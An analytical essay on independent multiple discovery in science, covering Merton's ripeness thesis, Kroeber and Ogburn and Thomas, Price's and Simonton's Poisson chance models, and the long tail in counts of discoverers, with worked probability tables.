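# Which kinds of research contributions are most often independently duplicated

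## What counts as a duplicated contribution

Multiple discovery occurs when two or more people or groups independently make the same scientific contribution. The standard example is the calculus, which Isaac Newton and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz each developed in the seventeenth century. Historians and sociologists have long used such cases to argue about how science progresses. If two people developed the calculus separately, perhaps neither was needed, and someone else would eventually have developed it. They have argued much less about which kinds of contribution are duplicated. Measurements, devices, theorems and new ideas are different kinds of contribution, and there is no obvious reason why researchers should duplicate all four equally often.

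Plenty of work seems to have had only one discoverer. In 1977 the mathematicians Fiorini and Wilson conjectured that every network of a certain class contains a triangle, and S. Fisk made the same conjecture at the same time. Tom Fowler proved it in his 1998 doctoral dissertation. Whitty (2014), in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*, notes that the long, computer-assisted proof appears nowhere else, and thinks it very unlikely that someone else would have proved the result that year, since few people had mastered the methods it needed. So the problem was posed twice, although as far as anyone knows it was solved only once.

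### The terms

In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, the sociologist Robert K. Merton (1963) used *multiple* for any discovery that scientists make independently of one another, whether in the same month or decades apart. A *singleton* is a contribution that only one person or group is known to have made. *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts that many of the eighteenth-century physicist Henry Cavendish's results were unknown after his death and that other people made the same discoveries again. Their discoveries looked like singletons until someone read Cavendish's papers.

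A *rediscovery* is an independent duplicate that comes years after the original, from someone unaware of it. Whitty's best example is the classification of the tilings of a plane by regular polygons in which every corner looks alike. Johannes Kepler classified them in 1619. The Frenchman Paul Robin did it again in 1887, the Scottish mathematician Duncan Sommerville in 1905, and the Italian entomologist Alfredo Andreini in 1907.

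A researcher is *anticipated*, or scooped, when someone else, working independently, publishes the result first. Every scoop involves a multiple, but the multiple may never appear in print, because the scooped researcher may give up.

### Four kinds of contribution

A *data-driven finding* comes from an instrument or a dataset. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, use dated records to reconstruct a clear case from structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Teams at the University of California, Irvine and Leiden University were both working on the same pair of bound proteins. Leiden collected its data first, in February 2012, seven months before Irvine. Irvine had pulled ahead by March 2013, and it deposited its finished structure in the field's shared archive one week before Leiden did. Irvine's structure became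 public in June and Leiden's in August. The Leiden team learned of Irvine's paper while its own was under review, and wrote that the two proteins fit together in essentially the same way in both structures.

A *technique* is a method or device for doing something. One example is the telephone, for which Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed patent papers on the same day.

A *theorem* is a proved mathematical statement. In 1971 Stephen Cook, in Toronto, proved that a problem about logical formulas is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Leonid Levin, in Moscow, reached a roughly equivalent result at about the same time.

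The last kind is the *concept or problem definition*, a new way of seeing a subject or a new question about it. The usual example is evolution by natural selection, which Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace each proposed.

A single paper can contribute both a concept and a theorem. In the mid-1930s Alonzo Church and Alan Turing separately proved that no mechanical procedure can settle every question of formal logic. Each first had to define what counts as a mechanical procedure. Church used a notation for functions, the lambda calculus, and Turing used an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The theorem was plainly duplicated. Whether the concept was too depends on how important one considers Turing's machine, and people who think it was the main contribution will answer differently from people who care mostly about the theorem.

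### The same result, described how finely?

Whether two contributions count as duplicates depends on how detailed the description is. Two groups can share a broad idea but differ in every detail, so their work counts as a duplicate when described in one sentence but not when described in a page. Any two papers that match under a detailed description also match under a vaguer version of it, so using vaguer descriptions can add duplicates to a count but never remove any.

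*Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) uses a fairly coarse criterion, "functional equivalence", which holds when independent papers build on the same idea to address similar problems. Church and Turing count as a pair under this criterion. So do James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the double helix of DNA and Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling's paper of the same year. It is doubtful that those two papers made the same contribution, and also that they were independent, since Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's X-ray data before they finished their model. The paper also treats a breakthrough as functionally equivalent to the earlier work it displaced, which makes the double helix equivalent to Linus Pauling and Robert Corey's incorrect triple helix. Because the criterion can group a right answer with a wrong one, it is closer to a test of whether researchers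 worked on the same problem than of whether they found the same thing.

At the fine end, the table of rediscoveries in *Re-inventing Willis*, a study of how scientists keep reinventing certain models of random growth, admits a case only when people found the same thing in the same way. Two well-known models, Yule's of 1925 and Simon's of 1955, count as different because their mathematics differs. Even under this rule the table is full. The branching process, which describes how family lines multiply or die out, goes back to Bienaymé and Cournot in the 1840s, and the table has six further entries for it, beginning with Francis Galton and Henry Watson in the 1870s. (The table collects reinventions, so its fullness is no evidence of how common they are.)

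Hill and Stein can use a number to set how similar two proteins must be to count as the same. Proteins are chains of amino acids, and the archive groups them by how closely their chains match, at 100, 90, 70 or 50 percent. Hill and Stein chose 50 percent, partly to get a larger sample, as they say in their *Online Appendix for Scooped!* (2024). They found that the titles of rival papers were about as similar at 50 percent as at 100, and that the main results were comparable when they kept only identical proteins. Some cases are still unclear, because a large protein can have several components, and a team that solves one of them has scooped only part of the work of a rival that solved them all.

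Duplication is easiest to identify in structural biology, where researchers studying the same protein are all trying to determine the same structure. Hill and Stein contrast this with economics, where two papers on whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment may use such different methods and settings that the earlier one does not scoop the later one. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist*, the management scholar Michaël Bikard lets readers set their own threshold for duplication. His public dataset of 10,927 pairs of papers includes four measures of similarity, among them how often later authors cite the two papers together and how many months separate them.

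Duplication is hardest to judge when the contribution is a concept. The economist Don Patinkin studied whether John Maynard Keynes's *General Theory* of 1936 was a multiple, as admirers of the Polish economist Michał Kalecki and of the Swedish economists known as the Stockholm school had maintained. He concluded that it was not, because the rivals had mostly worked on other theoretical problems, and where the problem was similar, their treatment of it was not part of their central message. *Keynes's German Contenders 1932-1944* contains the objection that stressing a work's central message neglects the established sociology of knowledge. Thomas Kuhn raised a related doubt about the supposedly simultaneous discovery of energy conservation. Knowing who wrote what and when would not settle such disputes, because the parties disagree about how to sum up the work.

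Comparisons between kinds of contribution can mislead when each kind is matched by a different standard. A theorem has an exact statement, which is why Whitty recommends studying mathematical discovery at the level of single theorems and lemmas. Concepts are less precise, with a name and a loose set of associations. Someone who matches theorems by their statements and concepts by their names will find that concepts are duplicated more often, mainly because matching by name is looser.

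### Duplication and replaceability

A contribution is duplicated when someone else actually makes it independently. Its *replaceability* is how soon and how fully others would have supplied it if its author had not. People who ask about multiples usually want to know about replaceability, but a contribution can be duplicated without being easily replaceable, or easily replaceable without ever being duplicated.

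A singleton may have been easy to replace. Merton argued, in Brooke's summary, that singletons are forestalled multiples: rivals were working toward the same result, saw it in print and turned to something else. Duplication may also be weak evidence that a contribution was replaceable. Without Irvine, the world would have waited two more months for essentially the same structure of the protein complex. Without Turing, it would still have had the theorem, but through the lambda calculus and perhaps with no imaginary machine for some time. Li and colleagues accept that science could have grown up around Church's framework instead of Turing's, and hold that it would have advanced anyway. They may be right, but their claim is about scientific progress in general rather than the specific contents of Turing's paper.

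A discovery also has to be noticed. Merton pointed out that a published result can go unnoticed, so a second discoverer who seems redundant may be the one who introduces it to the field. Kepler's early classification of tilings, for example, didn't help the people who later worked it out for themselves.

### How long would the wait be?

Some simple arithmetic connects the two ideas. Let *h* be the annual chance of independent discovery, meaning the probability that someone else reaches the result in a given year if its finder does not. A year then passes without the discovery with probability 1 − *h*. If every year is like the last, the probability that nobody has found it after *T* years is

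(1 − *h*)^*T*.

The probability that the discovery comes in year *t* is (1 − *h*)^(*t* − 1) × *h*, the probability of *t* − 1 failures followed by a success. Averaging *t* over those probabilities gives a mean wait of 1/*h* years.

| Annual chance *h* | Still unfound after 20 years | Mean wait | Even odds of discovery after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 1,000 years | about 690 years |
| 2.5% | 60% | 40 years | about 27 years |
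| 10% | 12% | 10 years | about 7 years |

The economist Matt Clancy made this calculation in *How common is independent discovery?* for annual chances of 2 to 3 percent, roughly the risk of being scooped on a project that several studies have estimated. At 2.5 percent a year, the middle row, some results that do have rivals would stay missing for a generation, even though the risk sounds modest to the researcher who faces it.

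The value of *h* implied by a scoop risk depends on how long projects last. If a project lasts *d* years and the chance of being beaten during that time is *s*, then *h* = 1 − (1 − *s*)^(1/*d*). Clancy first assumes that a project takes one year, and finds that 54 to 67 percent of results would still be undiscovered after twenty years. If projects take two years, the same scoop risk is spread over twice the time, and the figure rises to between 74 and 82 percent.

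The formula depends mainly on two assumptions, and Clancy flags both as weak. The first is that *h* stays constant. It could rise as researchers learn more about the surrounding area, or fall as the field moves on and nobody has a reason to look there. The second is that *h* doesn't depend on whether the original finder is absent, though that absence may draw others to the problem.

The other assumption is that *h* is the same for every idea, which matters more than it may seem. If a quarter of ideas have a 10 percent chance of being found each year and the rest have none, the average is still 2.5 percent. But after twenty years, 78 percent of the ideas remain unfound instead of 60 percent, and the mean wait for the whole set is infinite because three quarters of the ideas are never found. An average scoop rate is therefore a poor guide to any particular result, and if *h* differs between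 theorems and concepts, a rate pooled across both won't be accurate for either.

### Why lists of famous cases give no rate

The existing lists of known multiples cannot be used to estimate *h*, although they are long. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published 148 cases in 1922, Merton collected 264, and the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton collected 1,434, after what Li and colleagues describe as a decade of manual searching. As Clancy observes, nobody compiled a matching list of everything discovered only once, so these collections show that multiples happen but not how often. They also lean towards celebrated discoveries, which probably attracted more researchers than ordinary results do. Merton saw that historians also usually don't know how many people worked on the same problem and failed, and without that number nobody can say how much effort makes a discovery likely.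 He concluded that a discovery is inevitable only under certain conditions, which remain poorly identified. If funders cut the number of groups working on a problem to one to avoid waste, the discovery may no longer be inevitable.

Publication then stops many duplicates from being completed. The people best able to make a discovery independently are also the most likely to read about it, and after that they have little reason to carry on. An inventor who finds an existing patent drops the idea. A laboratory that sees its result in a rival's paper may shelve a half-finished project, leaving no published record of it. The duplicates that are published are mostly near ties, in which the slower group had gone too far to stop. The protein archive records some of the others. Journals require authors to deposit a structure before publication, and the archive keeps it confidential until release,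 which happens after a year even if no paper ever appears.

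## The view that any discovery is found again once conditions are ripe

If publication stops many duplicates before anyone completes them, perhaps someone else was already working towards nearly every discovery when it was published. One old explanation of multiples holds that this is normal. On this view, a discovery comes when a society has the knowledge, tools and interest it requires, and whoever makes it does so only shortly before others would have.

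### Kroeber and the state of civilization

The American anthropologist Kroeber (1917) gave an influential early version of this view in *The Superorganic*, where he argued against explaining the achievements of nations by heredity. He accepted that individuals inherit different abilities, but he thought that exceptional ability is about equally common in every large population, so it can't explain why one period achieves more than another. The achievements of Athens changed enormously between 550 and 450 BC, but the heredity of the Athenians cannot have changed much in a century. Kroeber concluded that the discoveries available to be made depend on the state of the civilization, and that heredity helps determine who makes them.

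Multiples were Kroeber's main evidence. Darwin had kept natural selection to himself for twenty years when Wallace's shorter statement of it pushed him to publish. Kroeber imagined that Wallace had died at sea and that Darwin had then fallen fatally ill before publishing. He could not believe that biologists would still lack a mechanism for evolution, so he inferred that other people must have been close behind Wallace, though the existence of one rival is weak evidence that there were others.

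Kroeber's other main case, the rediscovery of Mendel's principles of heredity, involved more rivals. Gregor Mendel presented his experiments in 1865 and published them in 1866, but biologists took no notice. In 1900 Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak each arrived at his principles within a few weeks of one another. Kroeber wrote that without these three, others would have announced the principles within a year. He called the history of inventions an endless chain of such cases, and his examples include the telephone, the discovery of oxygen and the South Pole, which two expeditions reached in the same summer.

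Kroeber's one reservation was that Beethoven, born in Newton's place, would have been very unlikely to work out the calculus, because ability may come in distinct kinds. He set the point aside as not vital to his argument, but it matters more when comparing kinds of contribution. If theorems and devices need different talents, more people may be able to duplicate one than the other.

### The list of 148

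Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, replaced Kroeber's handful of examples with a list of 148. They concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any single inventor, although nobody can know it in advance. According to the Society for the History of Technology's *William Fielding Ogburn*, Ogburn had once been impressed by eugenics but changed his mind under the influence of Kroeber and other anthropologists.

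The cases come from histories of science and technology. The list has 49 entries in physics and electricity, 27 in mathematics, 21 in chemistry and 16 in astronomy, and the rest come from medicine, biology, psychology and mechanical invention. All four kinds of contribution appear. Four astronomers observed sunspots in 1611, several inventors produced a telegraph in the 1830s, Blaise Pascal and Colin Maclaurin deduced the same theorem about hexagons, and Darwin and Wallace both proposed natural selection. Without a count of the contributions made only once in each field, the totals can't show which kind people duplicate most.

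Ogburn and Thomas had the most trouble with cases where one person's contribution was more complete than the other's. They left out the circulation of the blood because Andrea Cesalpino's contribution in 1571 and William Harvey's in 1616 were so different. But they included the inverse-square law of gravity, crediting both Newton and Edmond Halley, even though they admitted that Halley's part may have been smaller. A stricter standard for such cases would have shortened their list.

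Some of the listed duplicates are mistakes that two people made. Johann Wolfgang von Goethe and Lorenz Oken both decided that the skull consists of modified vertebrae, and Erasmus Darwin and Jean-Baptiste Lamarck both held that offspring inherit their parents' acquired characteristics. Merton later acknowledged that scientists sometimes reach the same error independently. So when two people propose the same concept, it may be good evidence that they had the same influences, but much weaker evidence that the concept is right.

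### Merton's argument

Merton turned the observation into an argument with four steps. First, knowledge and tools accumulate until a problem becomes soluble. Second, an appreciable number of investigators turn to that problem, either because society needs an answer or because earlier research has led to it. These first two steps are both necessary. *Classics in Historiography of Science* retells one of Merton's examples, the search for a way to find longitude at sea. Newton studied the moon's motion because the need was urgent. But he could not have treated that motion without the theory in his *Principia*, and the accuracy of available astronomical measurements still limited what he could do.

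Third, several of these investigators reach the answer. They may live far apart and know nothing of one another, but they have learned from the same body of knowledge and respond to the same problems. Shared methods also make the result depend less on any one person's ingenuity.

In *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, Merton (1961) hypothesized that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", including the ones that look like singletons. He thought singletons were the surprising cases and needed a special explanation. Brooke recalls that the physicist and historian Pierre Duhem, by contrast, had written that historians can never suppress their astonishment at simultaneous discoveries.

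Merton also had an unusual piece of evidence, the history of the hypothesis itself. Auguste Comte, Thomas Macaulay, Friedrich Engels and Albert Einstein were among the many who had noticed multiples and drawn much the same conclusion, and Merton found the hypothesis's main ingredients in Francis Bacon, some 350 years earlier. The hypothesis would then be a repeated discovery too, though it is hard to know how many of these people had read one another.

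Merton and Elinor Barber gathered 264 multiples. Of these, 179 had two independent discoverers, 51 had three, 17 had four, and the remaining 17 had between five and nine. Most entries in the older list, 90 of 148, also had two discoverers.

The large share of pairs in Merton's collection can support either side. If one person in each pair had worked on something else, two thirds of the collection would look like singletons, which suggests that little separates singletons from multiples. But historians who find a second discoverer usually don't find a third, and Kroeber had expected many discoverers. Merton could answer that a third person has good reason to stop once two others have published.

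### Were the singletons forestalled?

For the argument to cover all discoveries, most singletons must be the forestalled multiples that Merton took them for.

Unpublished work provides the best evidence because it cannot discourage others from seeking the same results. Others did rediscover results that Cavendish left in his papers. Someone could calculate a rate of rediscovery by counting all the results in such a collection and checking how many others had found before the papers became known. The usual account of Cavendish mentions only "many" rediscoveries, so it does not show how many of his results nobody else reached.

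Abandoned projects are another source. In 1884 Sigmund Freud was experimenting with cocaine and wrote to his fiancée that any number of other people might be doing the same. He guessed that the drug would be useful for the eye, but he put the work aside to visit her and suggested the idea to a friend, the ophthalmologist Leopold Königstein. Another friend, Carl Koller, then did the decisive experiment and got the credit for local anaesthesia. Merton tells the story to show how much Freud cared about priority. Freud and Königstein were also close to the discovery now credited to Koller alone, although the work was not fully independent, since Freud had talked to Koller about cocaine as well.

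Merton's remaining evidence comes from the way scientists behave. As early as 1828, followers of the French social theorist Henri de Saint-Simon complained that scientists hid themselves and worked in haste, afraid that a competitor would get there first. In a survey of eminent American scientists, rivalry ranked second to curiosity as a motive for work. Freud persuaded his colleague Josef Breuer to publish early because Pierre Janet had anticipated some of Breuer's results. Merton (1968), in *Behavior Patterns of Scientists*, found that James Watson's memoir of the double helix centres on a race for priority, with the California Institute of Technology as the main rival.

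People who hurry like this evidently believe that someone else is close. They may be well placed to judge, but they can also be wrong, and if they fear being scooped they have reason to hurry even when the chance is small. The behaviour also comes from races toward targets that several groups had already identified, so it is much weaker evidence about ideas that nobody knew to look for.

### What a genius does

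Merton rejected the apparent implication that great scientists are unnecessary if other people would have made every discovery anyway. Garfield (2004), in *The Unintended and Unanticipated Consequences of Robert K. Merton*, quotes the summary printed with Merton's 1961 article on the subject in *New Scientist*. The summary starts by observing that lesser scientists often duplicate the discoveries of great ones, and promises "a broader view".

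On Merton's account, others would eventually have made each of a genius's discoveries, but no single person would have made them all. The genius does the work of a considerable number of scientists of varying talent. His evidence was how often great scientists turn up in multiples. The 1922 list illustrates the pattern: Galileo appears in seven of its entries and Newton in five, with different rivals from one entry to the next. (Several of Galileo's are disputed claims to instruments such as the telescope and the thermometer.)

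A scientist can be hard to replace even when none of their individual discoveries is. Suppose a scientist makes ten discoveries, and each would have had a 10 percent chance per year of being made by someone else if that scientist had never lived. The mean wait for a given discovery is ten years. If the ten chances are independent, the mean wait for all ten is about 28 years, so losing the scientist could hold a field back for a generation. The loss would be larger still if the ten results were worth more because one person had connected them.

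### What the view predicts for the four kinds

Merton's conditions are accumulated knowledge, suitable tools and enough people paying attention, and they are the same whether the result is a measurement, a device, a theorem or a concept. So once a field is ripe, all four kinds should be duplicated at similar rates, and any large difference should disappear when we compare problems that the same number of capable people were working on.

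Merton did not claim to have shown this. One of his reasons for studying multiples was that comparing duplication rates in the social and natural sciences could help show how far those sciences resemble each other. He distinguished routine problems, which a scientist will solve once they work on them seriously, from basic problems, which may take several independent efforts to solve. But a basic problem can require any of the four kinds of contribution.

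New problem definitions fit the argument least well. Merton's second condition is that investigators have turned to the same problem, which they can't do before someone has posed it. A defender could reply that they only need to share a subject. This works for natural selection, because Lamarck had already offered an account of how species change, so Darwin and Wallace were giving a new answer to an old question. The reply is much weaker for a question that founds a new subject, so the view gives little reason to expect someone else to pose such a question independently soon.

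### Who decides when conditions are ripe?

The main difficulty is that people usually decide whether conditions were ripe after they know the outcome. They say conditions were ripe if two people made the discovery, and unripe if many capable people tried and failed. If only one person made it, they say that person got there before others could. Unless someone can identify ripe conditions beforehand, no outcome counts against the claim. Ogburn and Thomas conceded as much when they described inventions as both inevitable and unknowable in advance.

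Kroeber's treatment of Mendel makes the problem worse. Mendel had worked out his principles by 1865, which looks like a clear case of a discovery that came before the world was ready. Kroeber instead dated the discovery to 1900, writing that "It was discovered in 1900 because it could have been discovered only then." By that rule, a finding made before its field is ready does not count as a discovery. Kroeber may well be right that biologists could not have used Mendel's work before 1900, but that is a claim about when a field accepts a result. The three rediscoveries do not show that nobody could have found the principles sooner, since Mendel had already found them.

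It is also unclear what counts as part of the conditions. *Progression of the Inevitable*, an essay from the bicentenary of Darwin's birth, points out that Darwin and Wallace both reached natural selection after reading the same book on population, by Thomas Malthus. If the conditions include having read Malthus, the coincidence is less surprising, but then the discovery depended partly on one man's book. If they don't, the general state of biology has to explain why these two naturalists had the idea when so many others did not. Including more in the conditions makes it more plausible that they made the discovery inevitable, but less likely that they would have arisen anyway.

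*Final Multiple Discovery* (2026) collects further objections to this view. Critics say that some discoveries fit the pattern much better than others, that the view neglects the education, focus and passion of discoverers, and that it does not account for singletons (discoveries made only once). Merton's theory of genius partly answers the objection about individuals. He answers the objection about singletons by arguing that rivals were forestalled. This second answer depends on evidence that particular rivals existed. If it were applied to every singleton, no evidence could count against the theory. Li and colleagues have since looked for support in citation data instead.

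Merton's most useful reply was to weaken the claim. He granted that discoveries are inevitable only under conditions that nobody has identified well. For each type of problem, he wanted to calculate the number of independent efforts beyond which another one adds little to the chance of success. That number could vary widely between types. This weaker claim can be tested, but it means only that the chance of a discovery grows with the number of people trying, not that the discovery must come once conditions are ripe.

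## The view that duplication is chance among many attempts

If a discovery becomes more likely as more people try for it, then by luck alone some discoveries will be made by two or three people and others by no one. Derek de Solla Price, a physicist turned historian of science, quantified this idea in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). He imagined a thousand blindfolded people, each reaching at random for one of a thousand apples on a tree. Some apples are grabbed by one person, some by two or three, and many by no one.

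### The arithmetic

Suppose that *n* people might reach a result, that each has the same small chance *p* of doing so, and that they work independently. The mean number of discoverers is then *m* = *np*. Everyone fails with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is very close to e^(−*m*) when *p* is small. More generally, the number of discoverers roughly follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare, independent events. The probability of exactly *k* discoverers is

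e^(−*m*) × *m*^*k* / *k*!

In Price's apple example, *m* = 1 because each of a thousand people has a one in a thousand chance of reaching for any given apple.

| Mean *m* | Nobody makes it | One person makes it | Two or more make it | Multiples as a share of discoveries made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 9% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 84% |

The last column differs from the one before it because historians only see discoveries that somebody made. At *m* = 1, 63 percent of possible discoveries are made and 26 percent are made more than once, so about 42 percent of the discoveries historians see are duplicated. "Nobody makes it" means nobody does so within the period under study. A longer period allows more attempts and so raises *m*. If *m* is 1 over twenty years, the annual chance of independent discovery is about 5 percent.

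The share of discoverers whose work is duplicated is higher than the share of discoveries that are multiples, because each multiple involves several people. At *m* = 1, a thousand possible discoveries have about a thousand discoverers, and only 368 of those are alone. So 63 percent of discoverers share their result with someone, although only 42 percent of the discoveries made are multiples. Surveying scientists about whether anyone duplicated their work will therefore give a higher figure than counting discoveries, even if both are accurate.

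In the model, people work independently, so removing one discoverer doesn't change anyone else's chances. The probability that nobody else would have made the discovery in the period is e^(−*m*), which is 90 percent at *m* = 0.1, 37 percent at *m* = 1 and 5 percent at *m* = 3.

Merton wanted to know how many independent efforts a problem needs before another one adds little. In this model, the answer depends on *p*, each person's chance of success. Doubling the effort from *m* = 1 to *m* = 2 raises the chance of at least one success from 63 to 86 percent, but doubling it again to *m* = 4 adds only 12 points. If each person has a 1 percent chance, it takes about 300 people to reach a 95 percent chance of at least one success.

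### Fitting the historical lists

With a thousand possible discoveries and *m* = 1, the formula predicts 264 multiples, the same number as on Merton's list. The thousand is an arbitrary choice, so this match isn't evidence for the formula. It is more interesting to compare how the totals divide into discoveries made twice, three times and so on.

| Number of discoverers | Predicted, *m* = 1 | Merton's list |
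|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | not counted |
| One | 368 | not counted |
| Two | 184 | 179 |
| Three | 61 | 51 |
| Four | 15 | 17 |
| Five or more | 4 | 17 |

Simonton found in a 1978 paper, which he summarizes in *Abstracts 1-199*, that a Poisson distribution predicts almost all the variation in Merton's counts and in those of Ogburn and Thomas. He concluded, as Price's apples suggest, that people fail to make a large share of possible discoveries, so scientific progress is partly indeterminate. He also thought that the lists greatly undercount multiples, especially those with few discoverers. He gave luck such a large role that he considered the great-genius theory no more tenable than social determinism.

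The estimated mean, *m*, is near 1. Pairs make up 68 percent of Merton's list, which implies an *m* of about 1.1, and 61 percent of Ogburn and Thomas's, which implies about 1.3. Simonton later estimated that over one third of possible discoveries are never made, which requires an *m* below about 1.1.

His larger study, in 1979, covered 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors. He compared three explanations (chance, genius and the spirit of the age) using the number of discoverers in each multiple and whether eminent scientists took part in more multiples or were first more often. Chance explained the data best, followed by the spirit of the age. Merton's observation that great scientists are often involved in multiples is consistent with the chance theory, since someone who makes many attempts will also coincide with other people more often.

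The 1979 study examined the distribution within disciplines as well as overall, but two disciplines can both have Poisson-shaped counts and very different means. Such differences are also hard to detect in lists of this length. Ogburn and Thomas have 27 entries in mathematics, of which about 19 should be pairs if *m* is 1 and about 15 if it is 1.5. Chance alone moves the count by two or three, so a difference in *m* of that size between mathematics and chemistry could easily go unnoticed. These fits don't establish whether disciplines differ, and in any case a discipline contains several kinds of contribution.

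### Where the small chance comes from

Simonton's chance-configuration theory, developed in the 1980s, explains why *p* is small, which Price's model does not. It builds on the psychologist Donald Campbell's 1960 proposal that people produce ideas by blind variation and then keep the ones that work. In Simonton's account, a scientist's mind combines facts, methods and images more or less haphazardly. Most combinations are useless, but now and then one holds together, and the scientist develops it and tries to persuade others.

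Simonton (2015), in *Creativity and Discovery as Blind Variation (and Selective Retention)*, calls ideas "blind" when their probability of occurring does not depend on their merit. For example, a traveller at an unmarked fork is as likely to try the wrong road as the right one. His evidence includes the testimony of scientists. Michael Faraday wrote that even the most successful investigators realize less than a tenth of their suggestions and hopes, and Hermann von Helmholtz compared himself to a climber who keeps having to retrace his steps. These recollections show that good scientists have many bad ideas, but they are weaker evidence that the good ideas were no more likely to occur to them than the bad ones.

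Simonton (2021), in *Scientific Creativity*, turned the theory into a formula. Here *p* is something narrower than in Price's model: the chance that an idea occurs to one particular scientist at the outset. If *u* is how useful the idea turns out to be, and *v* is how far the scientist knew that beforehand, the idea's creativity is

*c* = (1 − *p*) × *u* × (1 − *v*).

An idea with *p* = 0.2, *u* = 0.8 and *v* = 0.5 scores 0.32. A routine solution, such as a known method for a particular differential equation, scores about zero, because any trained person thinks of it at once and knows that it will work. If originality in this sense carries over to Price's *p*, routine results should have more discoverers than highly creative ones, as long as equal numbers of people are in a position to find them. That condition often fails, because celebrated problems attract more people.

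A result that requires more pieces of knowledge, or rarer ones, also has a lower *p*. Suppose a discovery requires three pieces, and a researcher who knows all three has a 1 percent chance of putting them together. If half of a thousand researchers know each piece, and knowing one doesn't change the chance of knowing another, about 125 know all three and *m* is 1.25. If only a tenth know each piece, about one researcher knows all three and *m* falls to 0.01. In reality, researchers with a shared education tend to know the same pieces, so *m* would usually fall less steeply.

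In one area of mathematics, the number of qualified people grew quickly. Around 1980, the classification of the finite simple groups, an enormous theorem about the building blocks of symmetry, made many other problems soluble. Whitty suggests that such advanced tools discourage simultaneous discovery because at first only a small circle can use them, and its members coordinate their work. But within two years of the theorem that connected the classification to those other problems, Peter Cameron had written a survey that opened the area to mathematicians at large. Many more people could then attempt the theorems, though they were as deep as before.

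A blind search does not necessarily give the independent chances that the Poisson model requires. A computer program called BACON, one of Simonton's examples, rediscovered Kepler's law relating a planet's distance from the sun to the length of its year by trying one ratio of powers after another until it found a constant one. The search is blind because the order of the trials has nothing to do with which ratio is right, but it is not random, so two people who ran it on the same data would be certain to duplicate each other. Several psychologists, including Robert Sternberg and Liane Gabora, have opposed the blind-variation theory altogether. Price's arithmetic would still hold if that theory were wrong, because it requires only that the chances be small and independent.

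### Does news of a discovery change the odds?

The plain Poisson model assumes that people keep working on a problem regardless of what others publish. In 1983 the sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner proposed a "negative contagious" Poisson model, in which each discovery makes a duplicate less likely because news of it spreads and other people stop working on the problem. They thought this model fitted the historical counts better, and they tied it to a theory of scientific change that stresses communication and the spirit of the age.

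Simonton replied in 1986 that the contagion was too small to matter. The plain Poisson model is the contagion model with contagion set to zero, and the two gave almost the same predictions. The contagion he found, in his own data and in both older lists, was slightly positive, as if one discovery made the next a little more likely. Brannigan and Wanner's argument required it to be negative.

The counts support the reply, but publication probably has some effect, because researchers often drop a project once they see the answer in print. Counts can also look positively contagious when *m* varies between ideas, since popular ideas then collect many discoverers and obscure ones few, even if no one influences anyone else. If *m* follows a gamma distribution, which is a common pattern of variation, the resulting formula is identical to the one for positive contagion. So publication may well be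 stopping some researchers while differences between ideas push the counts the other way, leaving only a small net effect.

Communication also helps explain the timing of duplicates, which the plain model leaves out. A Poisson count of two is the same whether the discoveries came a week or a century apart. Simonton accepted that a contagious version of the model could explain why so many published duplicates are nearly simultaneous.

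### The long tail

The predicted and actual counts for Merton's list agree well up to four discoverers and then diverge, with 17 discoveries in the last row where the formula predicts 4. Li and colleagues found the same excess on a larger scale. They plotted the number of discoverers in four collections: Merton's list, Simonton's 1,434 cases, 880 multiples from the protein archive and 624 that they identified from citations. All four had long tails, meaning that discoveries with many discoverers were much more common than a Poisson distribution allows. They fitted a power law instead, in which frequency falls by a constant factor each time the number of discoverers doubles.

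Simonton found that the Poisson formula predicts almost all the variation in Merton's counts, while Li and colleagues found that the same list contradicts the formula. Both findings are possible because most of the variation lies in the difference between 179 pairs and 51 triples, which the formula gets roughly right. The tail contains few cases and hardly affects an overall measure of fit.

Merton's counts also don't fit a single Poisson distribution. In a Poisson distribution with mean *m*, the ratio of triples to pairs is *m*/3 and the ratio of quadruples to triples is *m*/4. Merton's triples and pairs give an *m* of about 0.85, while his quadruples and triples give about 1.3. His list has as many discoveries with five or more makers as with four, which would require an *m* of about 2.8. These estimates are rough because few discoveries had that many makers, but they rise steadily when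 they should be constant. If Simonton is right that the list is missing many pairs, the true rise is steeper.

Independent attempts can produce this tail if *m* varies among discoveries, although Li and colleagues take the tail as a sign that multiple discoveries are not independent. Suppose there were 1,230 possible discoveries with *m* = 0.8 and another 27, obviously worth pursuing at the time, with *m* = 5. Independent attempts would then yield about 179 pairs, 51 triples, 14 quadruples and 17 discoveries made five or more times, which is very close to Merton's list. A close fit was to be expected, because the model has four adjustable numbers and only four counts to match. Differences in *m* are therefore enough to produce the tail, but the fit is not evidence that ideas come in two groups. A smoother spread of *m*, with a few extremely appealing ideas, can produce a power law.

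Some outside evidence suggests that *m* does vary this way. In Clancy's review, independent discovery is fairly common for ideas that people know in advance to be important and less common for other ideas.

### Chance or ripeness?

Someone who believes that discoveries come when conditions are ripe can accept the Poisson model. As knowledge accumulates, more people are able to attempt a problem and each has a better chance of solving it, so *n* and *p* both rise, and *m* rises with them. At *m* = 10, people would miss fewer than one possible discovery in 20,000. Inevitability is then the chance model with a large *m*, and the two sides disagree about how many possible discoveries nobody makes.

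Simonton calls possible discoveries that nobody makes *nulltons*, and no list of multiples contains any. In 1986 he built six versions of the chance model. Some allowed the stock of discoveries to run out, some let people learn of one another's successes and failures, and some let the probability of success vary. All six produced the same distribution of discoverers among multiples but different numbers of nulltons. A good fit to the historical lists therefore cannot show which version is right.

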